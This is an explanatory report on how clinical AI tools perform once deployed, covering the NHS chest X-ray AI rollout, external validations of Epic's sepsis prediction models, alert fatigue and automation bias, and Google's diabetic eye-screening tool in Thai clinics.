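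Ramsay and colleagues studied the programme from March to September 2024. They interviewed 51 people from networks, trusts and suppliers, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and analysed 166 documents. Ten of the 12 networks took part, and the researchers studied three of them in depth, with two trusts in each. One of the two missing networks had joined late. The other was having extensive trouble with implementation and felt it had no time for the study, so the findings may understate the difficulties.

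| | Contract signed | First use on patients |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | November 2023 | December 2023 |
| Network A | March 2024 | September 2024 |
| Network B | May 2024 | July 2024 |
| Network C | September 2024 | January 2025 |

By first use, the three networks were 9, 7 and 13 months late, 29 months in total. Of these, 20 had built up before the networks signed contracts. Buying the software therefore caused more of the delay than connecting it, although in Network A slightly more than half of the delay came after the contract. Three networks are too few to show that the same was true across England.

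The first trusts in the programme began using the tools in spring 2024. They were in use in 24 of the 66 trusts by November 2024 and in 43 by June 2025, a year and a half after the planned start.

### Choosing a supplier

Each network ran its own competition and had to assemble a panel of radiologists, radiographers, IT specialists and other staff. The ten networks received between four and nine bids each, 6.6 on average, or about 66 in total. The panels chose two of the 16 suppliers that had applied. One network was still choosing when the study ended.

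Some panel members doubted they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. They also had to read a lot of documentation, some of it very technical. The bids often included diagrams of how the tool would connect to hospital systems, but these did not match the local systems the networks had described. Panel members thought a demonstration on their own imaging software would have helped.

Suppliers that lost their bids caused further delay. They sent queries to every network, ranging from requests for feedback to accusations of bias and legal challenges, and several network staff had never dealt with this before. The networks also had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts. Some appointed a lead trust to handle the contract and had the others agree to adopt it, while in other networks each trust completed its own. These arrangements added several weeks.

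Nuffield Trust's *Mixed-method evaluation of implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (2024), which reports early lessons from the programme, suggests considering a single national purchase. The case for this is strong, since ten panels read dozens of bids and ended up with two products. However, a national purchase would leave less room for local needs. For example, five networks wanted the software to check the position of feeding tubes, which mattered most to trusts with many safety incidents involving misplaced tubes. Each trust would also still have to connect the tool to its own systems.

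### Repeating the work in each trust

Trusts within one network often had different RIS and PACS products, so engineers had to repeat the integration in each trust. They ran test scans through the AI, checked that results came back correctly and in some places ran the tool in shadow mode before clinicians used it. One network had already standardised its systems, so it could develop a single set of priority codes for all its trusts. Another took the opportunity to move its trusts to a shared PACS, which delayed the installation but may make the next tool easier to install.

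Each trust also had its own approval committees and its own forms for data protection and patient safety, and many trusts were unwilling or unable to accept a form written for another. Some committees met infrequently, so a project that was ready could still have to wait for the next meeting. At one trust, the clinical safety officer, who signs off on patient safety risks, avoided this delay by joining an extended project meeting and reviewing the hazard documents there.

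Staff had little time for this work. The programme was supposed to relieve overstretched radiology departments, but it relied on their staff to choose, test and approve the software, partly during the busy winter months. Interviewees said that trusts with a dedicated project manager made faster progress. Elsewhere, clinicians and IT staff managed the project on top of their usual work and learned as they went.

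Seven networks also found it hard to quickly report baseline data on how their chest services performed before the AI arrived, which they had to do to receive their funding. Many of the required figures combined records from separate systems, which many trusts could not link automatically. For instance, analysts need to connect radiology records with the cancer registry to find out whether AI leads to earlier cancer diagnosis. Only eight of the 11 networks counted in the 2026 report had submitted baseline data, and some submissions had gaps.

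The interviews give good evidence that these obstacles existed, but they cannot show how many months of delay each one caused. Better technical standards would have helped with integration but done little about legal challenges, committee dates or the shortage of project managers.

### Results from the second phase

The evaluation's second phase looked at the tools in use. The team planned to study three trusts in depth and up to nine others in less detail, and to interview up to 32 staff and 18 patients, according to the protocol, *Mixed-methods Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics (Phase 2)* (Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2025).

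The Nuffield Trust published the main findings in an interview with three of the researchers in March 2026. Where the team could measure it, the AI had prioritised about 90% of the images that raised a high suspicion of cancer. Images with suspected cancer were more likely than less urgent ones to be reported within 24 hours. Staff generally liked the tools and valued them as a second check. Some trusts called back more patients for follow-up and others called back fewer, and the researchers could not say why. Results seemed better in trusts with enough CT capacity, which makes sense because a patient with a suspicious X-ray usually needs a CT scan next.

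The economic analysis found lower costs and slightly better health than just before the tools arrived, but the researchers called the health gain negligible. The saving is uncertain because trusts reported their set-up costs after the fact and left notable gaps. Some staff were also pulled away from their normal jobs to manage the project, and in some trusts this use of non-specialists delayed the launch.

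The government has presented the programme more favourably. The Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) reports that radiologists now analyse scans in four days on average, compared with eight days previously "for the most complex cases". An average for all scans should be shorter than a figure for the hardest ones, with or without AI. *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), an article by the consultancy KPMG in Civil Service World, gives the same fall for abnormal cases, which is a fairer comparison. But Ramsay and colleagues had found that some networks were also reorganising their reporting, and that some of these changes were shortening turnaround times before the AI went live. A before-and-after comparison would include those gains in the AI's apparent effect. LungIMPACT, a randomised trial reported in Woznitza, Smith and colleagues'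 *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026), found that prioritising X-rays requested by GPs had no significant effect on the lung cancer pathway.

About half of the trusts in England had chest X-ray tools in June 2026, and the government has committed another £20 million to bring them to the rest by 2029. Those trusts will have to connect the tools to their own systems and then check whether the tools work. Nuffield Trust's interviewees said that many trusts in the first round were poorly equipped to monitor the tools' effects, and that their ability to do so had apparently played no part in deciding which sites received funding.

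## How accurate are deployed tools when hospitals check them?

Once a hospital has connected a tool, it can do local validation, which means comparing the tool's predictions with what happened to its own patients. Epic's two sepsis models show why this matters. Hundreds of US hospitals use them, and several have published their results. Both models score every adult patient from 0 to 100, usually every 15 minutes, and alert staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital sets.

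### The first version

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which (7%) involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays, including 843 of those with sepsis, for a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%.

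Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians noticed, at the time they noticed it. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh considered Epic's definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful, though he did not think the company's analysis was wrong.

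*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports Epic's reply. The company argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but the model would have caught even fewer than a third of the cases, and its AUROC would still have been 0.63. Epic also noted that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who "otherwise might have been missed". An alert could have helped these patients most because they had not received antibiotics in time, but staff would have had to check about 38 flagged stays to find each one.

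Version 1's inputs included antibiotic orders, so its scores could also reflect a doctor's suspicion of infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test of this on 77,000 adult inpatients. The AUROC was 0.87 when the researchers counted scores from the whole stay, 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, close to chance, when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

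Version 1 had the same timing problem in two public emergency departments in Houston. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied 145,885 visits in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* and found 2,253 with both an alert and sepsis. In half of these, the alert came after the sepsis had begun. The PPV was 31% when sepsis counted at any time during the visit, including before the alert, but 7.6% when it counted only if it followed the alert within six hours.

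### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Unlike version 1, it uses a large set of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Epic can tune it to a hospital's past records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. Epic supplied these figures for *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of version 2 so far.

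The study covered 227,091 encounters, including hospital stays and emergency visits, at four US health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. Sepsis occurred in 7,401 of them (3.3%). All four systems had tuned the model to their own patients and were using it for live alerts, while version 1 ran silently on the same patients. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

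| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Version 2 was clearly better than version 1, which had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14% on the same patients. Version 2 also relied less on what doctors already suspected. When Wong and colleagues kept only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. In patients it correctly flagged, the warning typically came one to seven hours before the first of these orders.

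The most practical finding for a hospital about to switch the model on is that it still needs to choose its own threshold after tuning the model locally. All four sites had tuned the model, yet Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases at Emory's threshold of 37. Emory would have caught more cases at Michigan's threshold of 14, but with many more false alerts.

A hospital with a higher AUROC could still have a larger share of false alerts. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients.

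The model did worse at Michigan and Oregon, whose data came only from large referral centres. These centres had sicker patients, and more of their sepsis began after admission. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that version 1, tested across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters, also did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. One likely reason is that very sick patients without sepsis can look much like patients with it.

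The sensitivities in the table leave out some patients with sepsis (see the last row). Epic advises hospitals to ignore version 2's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because early scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. If those cases count as missed, Michigan's sensitivity falls from 60% to 42% (0.60 × 0.70) and Emory's from 60% to 54%. It was probably obvious on arrival that many of these patients were ill, so a prediction might not have added much. Still, a manager who hears "60%" may assume it covers everyone with sepsis.

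The study also counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so it missed untreated cases. Live alerts may have prompted some of those orders, which would make the alerts look more accurate. Sepsis rates changed little after the switch to version 2, so this effect was probably small, although the earlier rates could include the same distortion because version 1 had already been sending alerts at all four sites.

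### How many flags are false?

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston. The model ran in shadow mode for 31,951 stays and emergency visits from August to October 2024. Tufts used the general form of the model, which Epic had not tuned to Tufts patients, with a threshold of 25.

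Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the stays. The model's sensitivity was 62% and its specificity 87.6%. For 1,000 stays, these figures give:

- 1,000 × 3.3% = 33 stays with sepsis and 967 without
- 33 × 62% = about 20 true flags, leaving 13 cases missed
- 967 × (100% − 87.6%) = about 120 false flags

The tool would therefore flag about 140 of every 1,000 patients, and six of every seven flags would be false. The AUROC for the same stays was 0.86, which most researchers would call good.

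Raising the specificity would improve the PPV more than raising the sensitivity. If the model caught every case of sepsis at its current specificity, it would produce 33 true flags and the same 120 false ones, for a PPV of 22%. If it still caught 62% of cases but halved its false flags to 60, the PPV would be 25%.

### One result per stay or one per score

The calculation above gives each stay a single result. Researchers call this *encounter-level* (or patient-level) evaluation. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, or 192 in a two-day stay, and staff may get several alerts about one patient. In *prediction-level* evaluation, researchers judge each score by whether sepsis follows within a set time, such as eight hours.

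Suppose a patient develops sepsis 40 hours after arriving, and the score passes the threshold of 25 at four points.

| Hours after arrival | Score | Does sepsis follow within 8 hours? | Does the encounter-level result use this score? | Do staff see an alert if each one mutes the next 8 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | No | No | Yes |
| 30 | 28 | No | No | Yes |
| 35 | 42 | Yes | Yes | No |
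| 39 | 38 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For a patient with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues' encounter-level method uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which is 42 in this example. It counts the stay as one success and leaves out the two early alerts, whereas the prediction-level method counts two false alerts and two correct ones. For a patient who never develops sepsis, the encounter-level method counts at most one false alert, even if staff receive ten.

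The choice of method made a large difference at Tufts. The AUROC fell from 0.86 at the encounter level to 0.62 at the prediction level, and the PPV fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Part of the reason is that the encounter-level method takes the highest score from an eight-hour window for patients with sepsis, but from the whole stay for everyone else. Most patients without sepsis also had little time to reach a high score, since their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

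The bias can also make a model look less accurate than it is. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) applied a different model to 40,132 intensive care stays at the Charité hospital in Berlin. When the researchers took each patient's highest score, patients without sepsis had more chances to score high, because their data ran to the end of the stay (or to seven days) while the data for patients with sepsis stopped at onset. Matching the two groups on time raised the AUROC by 0.08.

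The Tufts figure of 0.62 is unusually low, even for a prediction-level result. Wong and colleagues found prediction-level AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for predicting sepsis within four hours at four sites that had tuned the model. Tufts had not tuned it, but its encounter-level result was well within the range of those sites, so the method of calculation probably explains more of the difference than tuning does. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission, starting at hour two, and averaged them. That average doesn't rise when the model scores patients higher early in a stay, when most sepsis begins.

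### What muting does to measured accuracy

Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. In the Berlin study, with the threshold set to catch 80% of sepsis, the model would have raised 0.55 alarms an hour for each patient without sepsis, or about 13 a day. Muting each patient's alarms for four hours after an alert reduced this to 0.14 an hour, or about three a day.

At Tufts, muting alerts for eight hours lowered the prediction-level AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that patients who develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early, which mutes later alerts that would have been correct. In the example above, the alert at hour 30 mutes the one at hour 35, so staff get their next warning one hour before onset instead of five.

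The drop to 0.53 probably overstates the harm. Muting does not change the scores, and a nurse who saw the alert at hour 30 may have been watching the patient more closely since. The prediction-level method calls that alert false because sepsis began ten hours later instead of eight. The result is still a good reason to test a muting rule before using it, because a rule that halves the number of alerts could remove the useful ones. A hospital could let a sharp rise in the score override the mute.

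The right way to measure accuracy depends on what a hospital wants staff to do after an alert. If staff put the patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, it makes sense to check whether sepsis occurs at any point during it. Wong and colleagues found that staff would then need to evaluate four to eight alerts to find one case. If a nurse has to go to the bedside after each alert because sepsis may begin within 12 hours, the number rises to between 21 and 35.

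### The definition of sepsis and the mix of patients

The disagreement over definitions continued with version 2. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 in shadow mode at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the Boston area. They had trained it on about 250,000 of the health system's own encounters. They then evaluated the same scores from 198,494 new encounters against three common definitions of sepsis. The PPVs below use thresholds that balance sensitivity and specificity.

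| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

A supplier could pick SEP-1 to advertise a high AUROC or Sepsis-3 to advertise a high PPV. Both definitions have legitimate purposes, so a hospital should choose the one that fits its reason for using the model. A hospital that bought the model to improve its official quality scores would learn little from a result based on Sepsis-3.

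The overall AUROC of 0.89 also depends heavily on which patients are included. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home without being admitted. Many of these patients are easy to rank, because someone with a sprained ankle is clearly at lower risk than someone with pneumonia. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was only 0.75. When Dutta and colleagues tested predictions of sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where sepsis is most common.

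Like Wong and colleagues, the Boston team found little or no loss of accuracy when they used only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order. But the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. Version 2 still uses records of procedures and drugs given as inputs, so hospitals have reason to repeat this check.

### Epic's other tools

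*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, the pooled AUROCs were:

| Tool | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.79 |
| Risk of death (End-of-Life Care Index) | 0.76 |
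| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 |
| Sepsis | 0.65 |
| Missed appointments | 0.62 |

The averages were consistently lower than the figures Epic had reported. Epic responded that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, and it cited the four-system study as evidence for its current sepsis model. That is a fair reason not to use 0.65 as an estimate for version 2. But the objection doesn't apply to hospitals that still ran version 1 in August 2025, and the other tools on the list may not have a newer version with a comparable test. The studies also differed widely in their patients and methods, so a pooled figure is a poor guide to how a tool will perform at any single hospital.

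A tool can have a good AUROC and still miss most of the patients it is meant to find. *External validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model* tested another Epic score on 704,764 primary care patients in three health systems. The score had an AUROC of 0.815 but flagged only 185 of the 2,362 patients who went on to have an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid use disorder within a year, a sensitivity of 7.8%. Its PPV was 6.9%, and it underestimated the risk of the patients who had these outcomes.

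### Sepsis models from other developers

Sepsis Watch, a model that Duke University has used in its own hospital since 2018, also performed well at four emergency departments in Ohio. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs of 0.906 to 0.960 on 205,005 visits to those departments. Duke had trained the model on its patients from 2014 and 2015, and the researchers did not retune it for Ohio.

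An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* by Valan, Prakash and colleagues, includes the PPVs. At 60% sensitivity, they ranged from 16% to 24%, close to those of Epic's version 2. The department with the highest AUROC had the lowest PPV. The two models' results are hard to compare because the Ohio test used a different definition of sepsis, covered only the first 36 hours after arrival, and counted an alert as correct only if sepsis followed within 12 hours. It also used past records instead of a live feed, and several of the researchers work at Duke. These results are therefore a reason for a hospital to try the model in shadow mode, which Valan and colleagues also recommend.

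Sepsis is much rarer in children, which makes false alerts harder to avoid. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) examined a purchased model in two children's emergency departments. After the model went live, 1,114 of 331,061 visits (0.34%) involved sepsis. A tool with the same sensitivity and specificity as version 2 at Tufts would produce about 21 true flags and 1,236 false ones in 10,000 such visits, a PPV below 2%. To reach a PPV of 15% with the same sensitivity, it would need a specificity of almost 99%.

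The children's model performed worse than its vendor had reported once the researchers accounted for the alert threshold and when each alert appeared. They attribute the difference to local workflows, documentation habits and patient mix. The model still had some use, since children received fluids sooner after its launch.

### What local validation has to measure

A hospital should start by writing down what it wants the tool to change, because this determines which outcome and which patients belong in the test. A tool for ward nurses should be tested on ward patients, excluding emergency patients who went home the same day. The hospital should also choose its definition of sepsis before looking at any results, or it may choose the one that makes the tool look best. Automated definitions misclassify some patients, so clinicians should check a sample of the records, as Dutta and colleagues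 did with 35.

The test should use only scores produced before a clinician acted, and record how much warning staff would have had. An alert that comes ten minutes before a doctor orders antibiotics is technically early but unlikely to matter.

To set the threshold, the hospital needs sensitivity, PPV and the number of alerts per shift at several possible values, with its planned muting rule applied. Sensitivity should be calculated over every patient with the condition, including those without a usable score. The hospital also needs to check calibration if staff will see the score as a percentage or if a protocol depends on it. It is also worth separating results by age group. At Tufts, the AUROC was 0.86 for patients aged 34 to 69 but 0.75 for those over 69, the group with the most sepsis.

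The number of sepsis cases limits how precisely a hospital can measure a tool's accuracy. Estimating a sensitivity of 60% to within five percentage points takes about 370 patients with sepsis, or about 11,000 stays at the Tufts rate of 3.3%. The three Tufts hospitals had that many stays in about a month, but a hospital with 500 stays a month would need almost two years. It could shorten the wait by also scoring past stays, if it can reconstruct what the live EHR contained at the time, or by pooling results with similar hospitals that use the same version of the tool and the same definition of sepsis.

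## What happens when a prediction reaches a busy clinician?

Two hospitals can run the same model at the same threshold and get different results if one sends the alerts to a nurse who has time to check the patient and the other shows them to whoever next opens the chart. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reviews hospital deployments and identifies five main ways of delivering a prediction.

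| Delivery | What staff get | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | A window they must respond to before they can continue | It interrupts work, and staff learn to dismiss it if it appears often |
| Passive display | A score on the chart or a dashboard | Nobody may look at it |
| Worklist | A ranked list of high-risk patients, for example for pharmacists | Someone has to be responsible for the list |
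| Link to an order set | A prepared group of tests and treatments | Staff may order things the patient does not need |
| Team message | A page to several named people | Two people may do the same task, or each may leave it to the other |

The choice also affects when a warning arrives. Ostermayer and colleagues studied a Houston sepsis alert that popped up only when a doctor or nurse had the patient's chart open.

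### Alerts that arrive after staff have acted

Clinicians often start treating sepsis before the patient meets the formal definition. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happened in the Michigan test of Epic's first sepsis model. In 85% of the 3,766 stays with sepsis, staff had ordered a lactate test, blood cultures, antibiotics or fluids before the patient met the criteria. The model flagged 38% of the patients with sepsis before they met the criteria, but only 20% before the first of those orders. The AUROC for scores from before the first order was 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

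This is a harsh test because doctors order lactate for many patients who turn out not to have sepsis, so the first order may reflect only a mild suspicion. The model also had less data at that point. But the Houston results support the same conclusion. The median warning time there was zero minutes, and Ostermayer and colleagues concluded that the alert gave doctors little help. Wong and colleagues found that Epic's second version gives earlier warnings.

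### Alerts that staff ignore

Staff who get too many alerts stop responding to them, which is known as alert fatigue. Amusa and colleagues describe a large example from two Duke hospitals, where an alert fired 175,357 times, an average of about four times per patient. For some patients it fired more than 100 times in 24 hours. Nurses ignored 86% of the alerts. Other studies in the review reported override rates of 49% to 96%. The Duke alert used the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs without machine learning, but a machine-learning score delivered in the same way could have the same problem.

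An override rate is hard to interpret by itself. If 86% of alerts are false, a nurse who ignores 86% of them may be making no mistakes. To find out whether alert fatigue is harming patients, a hospital also needs to know how many of the ignored alerts were correct.

False alerts also take up time. If a nurse needs five minutes to check each alert, the 135 alerts in the earlier example of 1,000 inpatients would take about 11 hours, or 17 minutes for each of the 40 correct ones. At Tufts, where Tuttle and colleagues counted 24 false alerts for every true one, staff would spend about two hours per correct alert. If half of the correct alerts concerned patients whom staff were already treating, as in Houston, the time per useful alert would double to about four hours.

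### Staff who cannot act on an alert

An alert may reach someone who believes it but can do little about it. A ward nurse usually cannot order antibiotics, so after a sepsis alert the nurse has to persuade a doctor. Ginestra, Giannini and Schweickert (2019), in *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System*, surveyed staff at the University of Pennsylvania about a sepsis alert. Among nurses, 42% found it helpful and 30% said it had changed the patient's management. Among "providers", a US term for doctors and others who can order treatment, the figures were 16% and 9%. The survey recorded opinions rather than actions, but it suggests that a nurse who passes on an alert may well meet a more sceptical colleague.

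Hospitals can also lack the staff to act on a prediction. Duke put a readmission score on worklists for discussion with case managers, who arrange care after discharge. According to Amusa and colleagues, staff could offer extra help to only about a quarter of the high-risk patients, because resources were short and the score did not indicate any particular action.

Deng and colleagues trace part of this problem to the start of development, when researchers often choose an outcome to predict because the data are easy to get. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a 2025 review of staff views, reports that some staff valued predictions most when the patient's data were unclear or when the alert came with a specific intervention.

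### Accepting a wrong output

Staff can also show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, calls an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest measurement of this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. With each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

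| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The size of this drop in accuracy may not carry over to hospitals, because the AI was simulated and wrong far more often than a hospital would accept. The table also compares wrong suggestions with right ones, so the drop includes any help radiologists got from the right ones.

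*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study in radiography, compared people's answers before and after they saw the AI's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. For students, the rise was 13.0 points and the fall was 9.6. Students' overall accuracy improved by 4.4 points, but their accuracy on images that showed disease fell by 3.4 points, a decline that a hospital would miss if it checked only the average.

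The harm was much smaller than in the mammogram experiment, possibly because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this, but it would support the English rule that radiologists read each chest scan before looking at the AI result. Warning clinicians that a system is unreliable may not stop them from following its wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, another 2026 review, cites chest X-ray research in which clinicians did so even after researchers had warned them.

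Automation bias also occurs in ordinary care. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

### Google's eye-screening tool in Thailand

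Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if doctors do not catch it early. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. The health ministry wanted to screen 60% of these patients every year, or about 13,500 per specialist.

Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. They often emailed normal-looking photos in batches covering several weeks, and the process could take up to ten weeks. Google's tool could detect signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, return a result in under ten minutes.

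In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues studied how nurses used the system at 11 clinics, visiting regularly over eight months to watch screenings and interview staff. Before the system arrived, several nurses had complained that doctors dismissed their assessments ("They don't believe us," one said), and they hoped its results would back them up.

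The first problem was image quality. The developers had trained the model on high-quality photos and designed it to reject poor ones. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the tool rejected more than a fifth of the images. Under the study's rules, a patient whose image was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse could see no sign of disease. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing photos to get them accepted.

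Slow internet connections caused further delays, because the tool ran on remote servers. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. With one photo per eye, each patient took two to three minutes, so a clinic uploading one image at a time could screen at most 20 to 30 patients an hour. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

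The fast results also created a problem, because the tool now recommended referrals on the spot, and a referral could mean a long journey and the loss of a day's pay. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study for this reason. The tool's accuracy figures would not reflect this, because those patients would never enter the data.

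Google changed the study's rules in response. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that eye specialists began reviewing rejected images alongside the patient's records, so a rejection no longer led automatically to a referral. The team also started design workshops with nurses, camera operators and specialists at future sites. The tool did let nurses identify a positive result immediately, and one nurse screened 1,000 patients on her own. Beede and her colleagues worked for Google, which makes their frank account of the problems more credible.

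### What later deployments of the tool found

The tool was accurate in Thai clinics. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested it on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. It detected 91.4% of vision-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who rechecked the images, and its specificity was almost the same as theirs. But the programme referred 31.5% of patients, including people with ungradable images or poor eyesight. Thailand has 200 retinal specialists, who would struggle to see nearly a third of everyone screened.

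Image quality was still a problem in India. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked 4,537 images taken at 45 sites from 2019 to 2023. Among images of good enough quality, the tool's sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. But it rejected 20.9% of all images, about the same share as in the Thai clinics, while human graders rejected 13.1%. It rejected 32.5% of images from patients over 60.

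These rejections happened partly because the developers had set a strict quality threshold to keep the diagnoses accurate. Brant and colleagues note that each institution could adjust it. A looser threshold would spare some patients a trip, but the tool would make diagnoses from poorer images. If every photo of a patient failed, the clinics also used eye drops to widen the pupil.

A fast result can also help patients follow through on a referral. Chotcomwongse, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Non-Digital, Clinical Workflows to Detect and Track Vision-Threatening Diabetic Retinopathy*, alternated weekly between AI and trained staff at a Thai community hospital for 32 weeks. The AI referred 201 of 645 patients. A specialist who reviewed the images agreed with 129 of those referrals, and 89% of these patients attended. In the weeks without AI, staff gave 164 patients a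 later appointment with a visiting eye doctor, and 48 of them (29%) were never examined. In a Rwandan trial described in *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, 51.5% of patients attended their referral after an immediate AI-supported result, compared with 39.6% after delayed human grading.

The nurses' worry about hardship was still reasonable, since 72 of the 201 AI referrals at the Thai hospital were probably unnecessary. These later studies suggest that more patients will make the trip if they hear the result before they leave the clinic.

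### Extra work for nurses

Nurses in the Thai clinics had to retake photos, wait for uploads and explain referrals. US nurses also describe extra work from AI in Wells and Park's *AI Comes for Nursing* (2026), published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Wells and Park held focus groups with nurses and combined their experiences into one fictional night shift. The nurse on that shift encounters at least eight kinds of AI. A remote "virtual nurse" interrupts her while she is with one patient to send her to another who might fall, and she spends much of the night correcting AI-written summaries.

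Wells and Park also report that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible if a tool makes an error. Their qualitative evidence gives a good idea of the tasks that AI can add to a nurse's shift, but not of how common they are or how long they take. It also can't show whether the tools save more time elsewhere, for example for doctors. A hospital could find out by timing nurses' and doctors' work before and after a launch.

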